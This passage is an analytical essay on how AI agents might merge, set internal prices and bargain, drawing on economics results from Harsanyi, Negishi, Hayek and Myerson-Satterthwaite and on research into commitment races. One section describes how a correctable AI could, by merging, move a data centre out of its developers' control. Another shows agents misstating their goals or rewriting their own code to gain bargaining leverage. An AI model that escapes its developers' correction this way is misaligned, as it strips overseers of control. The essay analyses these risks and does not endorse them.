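The founders have in effect bet on the weather, and the merged agent has settled the bet without any money. The stake is influence over what the agent does next, rather than something each founder owns. Critch and Russell use a similar example about a cake that may turn out to be red or green, where one person thinks red is 90 per cent likely and the other thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Each person expects a utility of 27 from betting on the colour and 20 from sharing the cake. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights on the two people's utilities can give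 both of them 27.

The proof turns the two founders into a single imaginary decision maker. Any Pareto-efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities, each calculated with that founder's own probabilities. An agent would maximise the same sum if it believed that somebody had secretly tossed a biased coin, with heads meaning that the world works as A believes and A's goal is the right one, and tails meaning the same for B. The starting weights are the chances of heads and tails. The weights shift because the agent revises these chances as it observes the world, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

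If both founders gave the same probability to everything the agent sees, their weights would never change, and the theorem would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum. When their beliefs differ, the weights can change quickly. If A and B each kept to their original forecast for three days, whatever the weather had been the day before, and it rained every day, the weights would be 64 to 1. B's weather forecasts would have left it with less than 2 per cent of the influence, even if they had nothing to do with alloys.

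This is efficient only by the founders' expectations when they merge. They can't both be right about the rain, and one will get 30 and the other nothing. If the true chance of rain is one half, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from sharing. Economists call agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs "spurious unanimity". *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers a group that must follow its members whenever they agree, and must not rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does too. In the paper's model, such a group can respect all its members' preferences only if they share a single set of probabilities. Averaging beliefs with equal weights violates the second requirement, much as the averaged agent left the safe closed although both founders wanted to try it.

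Sensible founders would therefore try to resolve their disagreement before betting on it. If B has seen a satellite image that A has not, A should treat B's forecast as evidence. Critch and Russell assume the founders have already done this, so each knows what the other believes and neither wants to revise its view further. Critch suggests that a founder might even accept a lower weight in exchange for the other's information. Two AIs that pooled all their evidence might disagree much less than people do, but they could still disagree if they started from different assumptions.

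A losing founder may also want to leave. Critch and Russell note that a contract of this kind works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. A full merger has an advantage here over a contract between separate agents, because B cannot leave after three rainy days if it has already shut down and the successor owns the laboratory.

### Whether AIs could merge, and whether they would want to

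So far, each founder has had a utility function that it can state and hand over. Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 post on what would follow if AIs could coordinate easily, and readers objected that a neural network's goals might be hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs could instead isolate the parts of each network that encode its utility function, and train a successor to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some networks had goals too entangled with everything else to isolate, designs with separable goals might outcompete them by merging.

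This reply assumes that separable designs are nearly as capable as entangled ones, and that the advantage from merging is large enough to make up any difference. Either assumption may be false. Even if the founders could isolate the right parts, they would need to understand the scores before choosing weights, because two networks may score outcomes on quite different scales. A learned scoring system may also be reliable only in situations like those it was trained on, so a powerful successor could find unfamiliar outcomes that score very highly but that neither founder would have wanted.

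A trained network may also lack complete preferences. Harsanyi's theorem requires each party to rank any two options, but an AI might have no settled view on many pairs. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends the theory to parties that each have several utility functions and make no judgement where those functions disagree. If A and B each had two such functions, their successor would have four combinations to respect. If it ranked options only when all four agreed, it would often have no ranking to act on, so the founders would need to agree on a further rule for those cases.

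Averaging two networks' parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour, does not merge their values. For example, two tiny networks might each multiply an input by one number and then by another. One uses 2 and 3, and the other uses −2 and −3. Both multiply the input by 6, so they behave identically, but their averaged parameters are 0 and 0, and the averaged network always outputs 0. Large networks can likewise store the same ability in different ways. Engineers can try to line up the matching parts before averaging, but even a successful average would not guarantee that the new network maximised an agreed combination of the two goals.

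In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi doubted that merging has a purpose. Assadi said that people seem to talk about merging because it sounds cool, and thought that nobody averages models for any practical purpose. Filan mentioned research on a somewhat cleverer method of averaging, but agreed that it was not widely used. Assadi could see much more use in simulating a possible business partner in a thousand situations to find out whether they would commit fraud.

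Assadi's remarks about averaging do not count against the merger Dai proposed, which combines goals instead of parameters. The question about the merger's purpose is harder to answer. Dai once conjectured that AIs able to read each other's code could achieve the same outcomes as AIs able to merge. If so, merging would make no new outcomes possible, but it would replace many negotiations with one. The merging AIs would still have a motive to misstate their positions when negotiating how much weight each one's goals would get.

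Merging also carries the risk of an irreversible mistake. Suppose B's assets are worth 20 to it, a successful merger would raise that to 22, and a failed merger would leave it with nothing. B should merge only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. In a single swap, B gains 2 if A delivers and loses 1 if it does not, so B can accept any chance of cheating below two in three. B therefore needs much stronger evidence to merge than to swap, even though the potential gain is the same.

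The founders could reduce the risk by transferring their assets gradually and watching how the successor uses them. This would reveal many honest mistakes, but a successor with a hidden goal might behave well until it had everything. The founders would also have to be willing to shut down. A system that cares only about how many protein structures the world solves has no reason to object, because a successor can solve them just as well. But a system that values its own survival or achievements would lose something by shutting down, and a successor that maximizes the weighted sum of the founders' utility functions might not make up for that loss.

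Many AI systems will not be free to make this choice. Developers may want an AI to remain correctable, so that people can shut it down or change its goals. Dai argued in 2019 that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not correctable or was correctable in a different way. Suppose A's developers can change A's goals, but nobody can change B's. If A's developers could also change the successor's goals, they could remove alloys from them the day after the merger, so B would refuse to merge. If they could not, A would have taken the data centre out of their control by merging.

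Dai saw this as a problem for AI safety. If merging brings large advantages, correctable systems will be at a disadvantage against systems that can merge freely, and developers will be under pressure to give up control. The seriousness of the problem depends on how much more agents can achieve by merging than by staying separate. A correctable AI can still trade a week of computing for a week of laboratory time, or buy the laboratory time, without its developers giving up the ability to correct it. Its developers could also negotiate with the other AI's owners and agree on joint control of a successor, but people would have to do the bargaining and checking that merging was supposed to make easy.

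## Prices and budgets inside a merged agent

After a merger, A and B no longer pay each other, but their successor still has to decide how to divide laboratory time and computing between proteins and alloys. Separate agents could settle this by buying and selling.

In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that, under standard conditions, the outcome of a competitive market, where everybody takes prices as given, maximises some weighted sum of the participants' utilities. With the right weights, a merged agent would therefore choose the same outcome as a market.

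### The same allocation from weights and from budgets

In the original swap, each week of a resource was worth as much as the last. Now suppose that there are 100 units of laboratory time and 100 units of computing, and that extra units add less and less:

A's utility = 0.75 ln(laboratory time) + 0.25 ln(computing)

B's utility = 0.25 ln(laboratory time) + 0.75 ln(computing)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount every time a quantity doubles, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40.

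The founders agreed on weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. In the weighted sum, laboratory time counts for 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 when it serves A's goal and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 when it serves B's. The successor does best when the last unit of time adds the same amount in either use. With logarithms, this means dividing the time in the ratio 0.45 to 0.10, so A's goal gets 81.8 units. For computing, the ratio is 0.15 to 0.30, so A's goal gets 33.3 units.

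Suppose the agents had stayed separate and bought resources in a market, A with 60 tokens and B with 40. Laboratory time costs 0.55 tokens per unit and computing costs 0.45. With these utility functions, A does best by spending three quarters of its tokens on laboratory time, and B by spending three quarters on computing.

| | Laboratory time | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| A buys | 45 / 0.55 = 81.8 | 15 / 0.45 = 33.3 |
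| B buys | 10 / 0.55 = 18.2 | 30 / 0.45 = 66.7 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Demand in the market equals supply, and the resulting allocation is the same as the successor's. A weight of 0.6 has the same effect as owning 60 per cent of the tokens.

The market prices also appear in the successor's calculation, as marginal values. One more unit of laboratory time would raise the weighted sum by 0.45 / 81.8 = 0.0055, and one more unit of computing by 0.0045. These are the market prices divided by 100, because the budgets add up to 100 and the weights to 1. The successor therefore trades off one resource against the other at the same rate as the market did, even though it no longer uses tokens.

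In a market, however, budgets normally depend on what people own. Negishi's proof shows how ownership determines the weights. It starts with any set of weights, finds the best allocation under them, and uses the marginal values as prices. Anyone who receives more at those prices than what they brought is worth gets a lower weight, and anyone who receives less gets a higher one. Negishi proved that some set of weights balances every budget, and that the resulting allocation and prices form a market equilibrium.

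Suppose A brought all the computing and B all the laboratory time. At weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A's share costs 60 tokens, but its computing is worth only 45, so A's weight is too high. The budgets balance at equal weights, when both prices are 0.5. B then gets 25 units of laboratory time and 75 of computing, more of both than the merged agent would give B's goal at a weight of 0.4. If B could count on competitive prices, it would rather trade than accept that weight.

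### Where the equivalence stops

A weight can differ from a budget share. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2021) describes the general rule for markets in which buyers arrive with fixed budgets. For a large class of tastes, the equilibrium maximises the sum of each buyer's budget multiplied by the logarithm of that buyer's utility. Budgets and weights matched in the example because its utilities are already logarithms.

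Suppose instead that extra units never lose value, so that A's utility is 0.75 per unit of laboratory time plus 0.25 per unit of computing, and B's is the reverse. If A has 90 tokens and B has 10, the equilibrium prices are 0.75 for laboratory time and 0.25 for computing, and B can buy 40 units of computing. But a merged agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would allocate nothing to B's goal. A unit of computing adds 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 to the weighted sum when it serves A's goal, but only 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 when it serves B's.

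Negishi's theorem still holds in this case, but the matching weights are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The weights are inversely proportional to what an extra token is worth to each buyer, and here a token is worth three times as much to B as to A. Even these weights leave a tie over who gets the computing, like the tie between paperclips and staples, so B would need a further rule to secure the 40 units that its small budget secures without one.

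Negishi also assumed that returns never increase with scale, and the proof doesn't cover resources that come in indivisible lumps. Suppose two identical processors are available for the night. One job needs both and is worth 10, and another needs only one and is worth 6. The best plan is to run the job worth 10, but no price per processor leads to that plan. To keep the smaller job from running, each processor would have to cost at least 6, and the larger job would then cost at least 12, more than it is worth. A merged agent that knew both values could run the larger job. A market would need a separate price for the pair, such as 8, with a single processor priced at 7.

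The theorem also doesn't guarantee that traders will find the right prices. Goktas and colleagues recount that economists long hoped to prove that prices would always settle if sellers raised them when demand exceeded supply and lowered them when supply exceeded demand. Herbert Scarf then constructed an economy in which this process never settles. It does work in several simpler types of market, where it is equivalent to a standard optimisation method that a computer could run by itself. Goktas and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain on the problem of finding a market's equilibrium: "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market". By that reasoning, a merged agent can't avoid a hard calculation just by setting up a market inside itself, although a market does spread the work over many machines.

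### Scattered knowledge inside one agent

All these calculations assume that the successor has the relevant facts in one place, but a successor running on thousands of machines might not. One machine might have data showing that a robot arm is about to fail, while another might have data showing that an experiment is going better than planned.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that this is the central problem of any economy. The facts that matter change every day and are scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and users all over the world economise on it. They don't need to know which of the two happened, only how much scarcer tin has become relative to other things, which they can learn from the price.

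Hayek thought that even a single mind in control of a small economy would need something like prices. A number attached to each resource would let it make small adjustments by comparing a few numbers, instead of reconsidering its whole plan every time something changed.

Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, notes, however, that a planner with all the information in one place can calculate the best allocation and impose it, and that some methods of calculation never produce prices. Such a planner doesn't strictly need prices, though they might still be a convenient shortcut.

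The case for prices is much stronger when information is scattered. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. This holds even if everyone is honest.

Segal illustrates the idea with one object and two agents. Suppose the object is an idle processor and the agents are two machines, each with a job worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the common goal. If both machines reported their values in full, they would send four bits. Two bits are enough if machine 1 reports only whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and machine 2 then decides who gets the processor.

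| Machine 1 reports | Machine 2's own value | Processor goes to | Supporting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Machine 1 | 0 |
| Low | 1, 2 or 3 | Machine 2 | 1 |
| High | 0, 1 or 2 | Machine 1 | 2 |
| High | 3 | Machine 2 | 3 |

In every row, the job that gets the processor is worth at least the supporting price, and the other job is worth no more than that. Neither machine mentioned or paid a price. But anyone who followed the exchange could work out the price, and without that information they could not be sure the processor had gone to the better job.

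Prices save a lot of communication only when a short list of them is enough. Nisan and Segal show that if the items are indivisible and their values depend on each other in arbitrary ways, every possible bundle may need its own price. Thirty items can form more than a billion bundles, and finding the best allocation can take as much communication as one agent describing its preferences in full. If the items are identical and a slightly worse allocation is acceptable, the agents need far fewer messages.

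A merged AI could also move much more information than the central planners Hayek described. Hayek stressed that local knowledge gets lost when people turn it into statistics for a central office. Machines with a common design could send their full records instead, at least when the records were small or the decision was not urgent. Internal prices would be most useful for the many quick decisions where sending everything would take too long.

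### Companies and food banks

Large companies already set internal prices, called "transfer prices", for what one division supplies to another. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarises the textbook rule, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out in 1956. Under this rule, the best transfer price is the product's market price or, if there is no market, the supplying division's cost of making one more unit. In the second case, the rule in effect uses marginal values as prices, as the merged agent does.

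Baldenius (2008), in *Internal Pricing*, considers the rule of limited practical value because headquarters usually doesn't know what one more unit costs. The supplying division does know, but companies mostly pay division managers according to their own division's profit, so managers have a reason to overstate costs. Suppose a component costs 4 to make and is worth 6 to the next division. If the supplier's manager claims it costs 7, the buyer refuses and the company loses a gain of 2. Baldenius finds that letting the managers negotiate often works better than relying on reported costs, though it has its own problems. For instance, a manager may hesitate to invest in better equipment if the other division will get part of the benefit through bargaining.

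Companies need internal prices because their knowledge is scattered, but much of their difficulty comes from managers with conflicting interests. A merged agent's knowledge would also be scattered, but its parts would not have conflicting interests if they really shared its goal.

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to regional food banks across the United States, is closer to that situation. It used to offer each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) explains that this went wrong because the charity didn't know what food banks already had from local donors. In one recurring example, it offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho when that food bank's warehouse was full of them.

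In 2005 the charity introduced an artificial currency called shares. Food banks use shares to bid for truckloads of food in two auctions a day. They can save shares, but they can't exchange them for dollars or spend them elsewhere. Smaller food banks can also borrow shares. Every night the charity redistributes the shares that food banks spent that day, in proportion to a measure of poverty in each area. It rejected real money because food banks in richer areas would have been able to buy more. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

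The system resembles the merged agent's calculation. The charity sets each area's budget according to how much that area should count, much as the founders expressed their agreement as weights. The auctions then show what each type of food is worth. Prendergast reports that one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because many food banks already had plenty of produce. Loads that nobody wanted could have negative prices, so a food bank earned shares by taking them.

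In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used detailed bidding data to estimate the benefit of the auctions. Compared with the old queue, they were equivalent to a 32.7 per cent increase in food. About 36 per cent of that gain came from letting food banks signal how strongly they wanted a load. Another 48 per cent came from allocating many loads at once instead of one by one, so that food banks could see everything on offer before they chose.

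This is good evidence that prices help units with a common purpose, but weaker evidence that such units need a currency. A planner who received honest reports could also allocate loads in batches and ask how strong each need is. Altmann's estimate measures the effect of batches within an auction system, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain without shares.

Food banks also don't share a goal as fully as the parts of a merged agent would, since each is responsible for people in its own area. Altmann estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a load under the queue as under the auctions, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. Some of that food would have done more good elsewhere. If food banks could state their needs without spending shares, they would have a similar reason to exaggerate. Bidding with shares prevents this, because a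 food bank that bids high for cereal today has fewer shares left for pasta tomorrow.

Shares also give food banks a reason to part with surplus food, because a food bank can sell food from its own warehouse for shares. These sales added around 12 million pounds of food a year. Shares are money in the strict sense here, because the seller accepts them only to spend them later. A food bank that cared equally about every hungry person in the country would have offered its surplus for free.

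Prendergast notes that artificial currencies like this are rare. Shares work partly because so much food arrives every day that a food bank can wait, and because the same food banks will be bidding for years. A merged agent's machines could meet both conditions if they shared a steady flow of computing. But for a single large decision, such as where to build a laboratory, they would have no reason to save their tokens.

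### Markets inside computers

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed using markets to run computer systems. Programs would pay for processor time and storage, charge each other for services, and pass their costs on to whoever used the final result. The companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes auctions for processor time and negotiated rent for storage. A program would keep its place in memory only if others paid it enough for its services to cover the rent.

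Prices would let each program make decisions that otherwise need a central rule, such as whether to store a result or recalculate it for each request. Suppose a program gets ten requests an hour and each recalculation costs 3 tokens. Storing the result saves 30 tokens an hour, which is worthwhile if storage costs 20 tokens an hour. If other programs need memory more urgently and the price rises to 35, the program should delete the result. It can make the right choice without any information about those other programs.

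Miller and Drexler designed the system mainly for networks in which programs serve different owners. They acknowledge that if one person owns everything, the currency "simply circulates". Running it takes some computing, but it provides accounts that can guide decisions. This describes a merged agent well, because payments between its parts cannot make the whole richer.

They also expected the best method to depend on the size of the transaction. For very small tasks, even simple bookkeeping uses more resources than it saves. Medium-sized tasks justify keeping accounts but not negotiating, and only large tasks justify a full market. This suggests that a merged agent should use fixed rules for routine operations and explicit prices for expensive resources.

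### Prices without balances

If every part of the merged agent has the same goal, none gains by exaggerating. The agent can then use prices purely as information. Suppose a scheduler announces a price for each resource, and each unit asks for more as long as the next unit of the resource would add at least that price to the common goal. (Here the weighted sum is multiplied by 100, to match the earlier prices.)

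The scheduler might start with a price of 0.50 for both resources. The unit that works on proteins asks for 45 / 0.50 = 90 units of laboratory time, and the unit that works on alloys asks for 20. Together they ask for ten more than there are, so the scheduler raises that price. They ask for 30 and 60 units of computing, ten fewer than there are, so it lowers the price of computing. At 0.55 for laboratory time and 0.45 for computing, requests match supply, and the allocation is the same as the market's. Neither unit has a balance or pays anything. Each treats the price as an estimate of what the resource could achieve elsewhere.

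Honesty can also reduce the communication agents need. Fadel and Segal (2009) point out in *The communication cost of selfishness* that when agents are selfish, their messages may have to reveal enough to calculate the payments that keep them truthful, as well as the decision itself. In *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) constructed a decision that depends on a short fact known to Alice and a long list of yes-or-no facts known to Bob. If both are honest, Alice sends her fact and Bob announces the result, which takes about two dozen bits for a list of a million entries. But if Alice needs an incentive to tell the truth, they must exchange on the order of a million bits, because the right payment depends so precisely on Bob's whole list.

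This example shows that a merged agent could sometimes make decisions that would be impractical for separate agents who had to pay each other to be honest. Rubinstein and colleagues built it to make the gap as large as possible, so the payments may usually cost less.

Units that share goals can still make honest mistakes, and budgets offer some protection against them. Suppose a fault makes the protein unit's estimates of value ten times too high for both resources. Without budgets, it would get 97.8 units of laboratory time and 83.3 of computing. With a fixed budget of 60 tokens, the fault would make no difference, because the unit would still divide its tokens in the same proportions.

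But if protein research really had become ten times as valuable to the common goal, the successor should move resources to it, and a fixed budget would prevent that. The successor could instead compare each unit's predictions with its results and correct predictions that were regularly too high. It could also limit what any unit can use in a day, to contain the damage from a fault while somebody looked for the cause. Such a limit is a ration rather than a currency, because other units don't accept it in exchange for anything.

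The case for real balances is stronger if the units only approximately share a goal. Engineers might train each unit to do well on its own measure of success, such as the number of structures it solves, because its effect on the common goal is hard to measure. A unit trained this way could learn to overstate its needs, much as a division manager does when pay depends on the division's profit. Tokens would make exaggeration costly, but they could also lead units to pursue tokens at the expense of the common goal, by charging other units too much or keeping useful resources to themselves.

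## Agreeing on terms when each side has private information

Two separate agents often have reason to lie to each other, unlike parts of one agent that share a goal. Whenever A and B could gain by cooperating, they have to choose one of the efficient outcomes (bargaining) and then make sure that both keep to it (enforcement). Readable code, mediators and treaty bots help with enforcement, but A and B would still have to bargain even if every promise were unbreakable.

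Private information can then prevent A and B from reaching a deal that would have helped both. In the laboratory project, this could happen if only A knew what the project was worth to it and only B knew what the disruption would cost.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that two parties often cannot avoid this loss, whatever procedure they use. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of one indivisible item, such as a week of B's laboratory time. Each knows only its own value for the item, and they can pay each other any amount. The theorem assumes that:

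- their ranges of possible values overlap, and every value within each range is possible;
- the two values are independent, so neither party's own value tells it anything about the other's;
- each party can refuse to take part after learning its own value;
- no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a trade in exactly those cases where the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

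The proof can cover every procedure because of the revelation principle. If both parties play a procedure as well as they can, a coordinator could instead ask each for its true value, work out what each would have done in that procedure, and carry out the result. A party that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which contradicts the assumption that it was already playing as well as it could. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which neither party can gain by lying.

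In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the two traded whenever the value was higher than the cost, their average combined gain would be 1/6. Both would report honestly if the buyer paid the seller's reported cost and the seller received the buyer's reported value, because neither could improve its own price by lying. But each would then receive the whole gain from the trade. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and somebody else has to supply the remaining 0.4. The average subsidy is 1/6, as large as the entire average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy is enough.

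Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A simple game can achieve this, in which both parties name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

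| | Chance of a trade | Average gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever value exceeds cost | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

The loss from missed deals is modest because they are the least valuable ones. Even a fixed price, which leaves nothing to negotiate, can limit the loss to half of the possible gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value (McAfee 2007, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*).

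Neither money nor better enforcement removes the loss, since the theorem already lets the parties pay any price and assumes that they abide by the result. But commitment can help if the parties make it before they learn their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme that is fully efficient without a subsidy, but can leave a party expecting a loss once it knows its own value. In the standard example, each party could expect to gain 1/12 when it signs up, but a buyer who then finds that its value is below about 0.41 would want to leave. Two AIs could use such a scheme if they signed a standing agreement before they knew what each project would be worth, and neither could withdraw later.

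The theorem also has exceptions. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, they can set a price of 2 and trade whenever both are willing, without missing any worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia (2014) find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is sometimes possible when an extra unit of money isn't always worth the same to a party.

### More traders, or verified facts

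*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. One simple rule illustrates why. A market operator collects everyone's reports, works out which trades are worthwhile and cancels the least valuable one. The remaining buyers pay the value reported by the buyer in the cancelled trade, and the remaining sellers receive the cost reported by its seller. Nobody who trades can improve their own price by lying, and the operator never has to add money.

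With ten buyers and ten sellers whose values follow the standard example, cancelling that trade loses about 6 per cent of the possible gain (counting the operator's surplus as part of the gain). With 100 of each, it loses about 0.06 per cent. Currency can help indirectly by making it easier for many buyers and sellers to meet in one market, though it does not solve the problem between A and B.

This kind of market doesn't help if B's laboratory is the only one of its type, but B could instead prove its costs to A. When proof is possible, everyone may end up providing it. Laboratories with the highest costs prove them to get a better price. A then infers that a silent laboratory has lower costs, so those with the next-highest costs prove theirs too, and so on. But DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this process can stop early, for instance if proof is expensive or reveals other private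 information.

*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example in which country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2, whose army may be weak or strong. Country 2 must decide whether to admit inspectors, who could establish the army's strength but would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

Suppose the territory is worth 1, a strong country 2 would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war. It keeps the inspectors out, because if it let them in, country 1 would offer it no more than 0.5 and might also attack the weak point. If country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

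Country 2 could avoid this by making its disclosure conditional. It could commit to admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong country 2, say, 0.6 of the territory. Country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.3.

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this idea. Each agent submits a device that reads the other agents' devices. If the devices all match, the agents share their private information and carry out an agreed plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure against that punishment. This includes efficient outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem otherwise rules out.

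The result depends on demanding conditions. An agent can stay silent but cannot fake a disclosure, and it must be able to make both its actions and its disclosures conditional on what the other agents' commitment devices do. The agents must also start with the same probabilities about one another's private facts, submit their devices simultaneously and share a source of randomness. They do not need a trusted third party to enforce the deal.

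DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed a program that does not require the other side to run an exact copy of it. Like other programs that simulate their opponents, it occasionally cooperates without checking its opponent. If it does this 1 per cent of the time, an opponent that cheats can gain at most about 2 per cent of the highest payoff in the game.

An agent's code may contain the facts it wants to keep private. To avoid revealing them, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an idealised standard that no present AI system meets. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring agents to reveal their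 strategies or source code may be impractical.

### Bargaining over the weights of a merged agent

Two AIs that want to merge face the same problem, except that they must agree on weights for their goals instead of a price. Suppose A and B could gain 100 hours of laboratory time by merging, and neither would get any otherwise. A's goal gains 1 for every hour it receives. B's goal gains 10 times the square root of its hours, so it benefits most from the first few. Either goal would gain 100 from having all the time.

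The best-known rule for dividing such gains is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the outcome with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged, so a party cannot win a larger share just by rescaling its utilities.

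Other rules give different answers. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The founders could also put both utility functions on a scale from 0 to 100 and use equal weights.

| Rule | Hours for A | A's gain | B's gain | A's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50% |
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 | 57.7 | 46% |
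| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 45% |

All three outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and each rule has a reasonable defence. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the Nash solution. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, making better outcomes possible for a party never leaves that party worse off. Equal weights give the largest total on the agreed scale. A prefers equal weights and B prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so they would have to bargain over which rule to use.

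Even if they agreed on Nash's rule, each could gain by lying. If B claimed that every hour was worth the same to it, the rule would give each of them 50 hours, and B's true gain would rise from 57.7 to 70.7. If A convinced B that it could secure a gain of 20 without merging, A would get 73.3 hours instead of 66.7. But if A claimed it could secure 60 alone and B claimed 80, no division of the 100 hours would satisfy both, and they would not merge.

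Conditional disclosure could help by letting the founders inspect each other's goals and assets before they fix the weights. However, inspecting A's strength might also reveal how to break into its data centre. B could also change its goal before the inspection, so that every hour really did matter equally to it. The inspectors would then find nothing false, and B would still get its 50 hours.

### When commitment makes bargaining worse

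Changing one's own goal to get a better deal is a kind of commitment, and an agent gains most from it by acting before the other side does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

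An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

Suppose they are dividing 100 units and each can commit to demanding 60. If neither commits, they split the units equally. If only one commits, the other sees this and accepts 40. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. Each does better to commit if the chance that the other has committed is below 20 per cent. If each commits with exactly that probability, neither gains by changing its plan, and each gets 48 on average. If the demand is 90 instead, the probability rises to 80 per cent and the average falls to 18. In both cases, they would be better off if neither could commit, because each would then get 50.

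An AI could promise to drop its demand if it turned out to be incompatible with the other AI's. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the other AI could exploit this promise by demanding a lot and waiting for the first to back down. Greater transparency does not necessarily help. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

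This can happen even when neither party is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and they go to war when they meet. In the merger above, A could bind itself to take no less than the 66.7 hours it gets under the Nash solution, and B to take no less than the 38.2 hours it gets under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The merger would then fail, although their demands exceed the available time by only about five hours.

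Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent AI might not foresee this and hold back, because the pressure is to commit early, before it has had much time to think, so it may be less wise then than it will be later. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but an AI could bind itself permanently by altering its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

*Boomerang*, a proposed protocol, requires a delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others decide. The protocol helps only if the parties adopt it before they start making commitments.

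### Safe Pareto improvements

Another remedy is meant to make bargaining failures less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the term with an example about two countries that both want a desert.

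Each parliament appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both representatives bring an army, because a country without one is open to invasion. The parliaments can agree on different instructions, under which the representatives leave their armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. The actual results are:

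| | With armies | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

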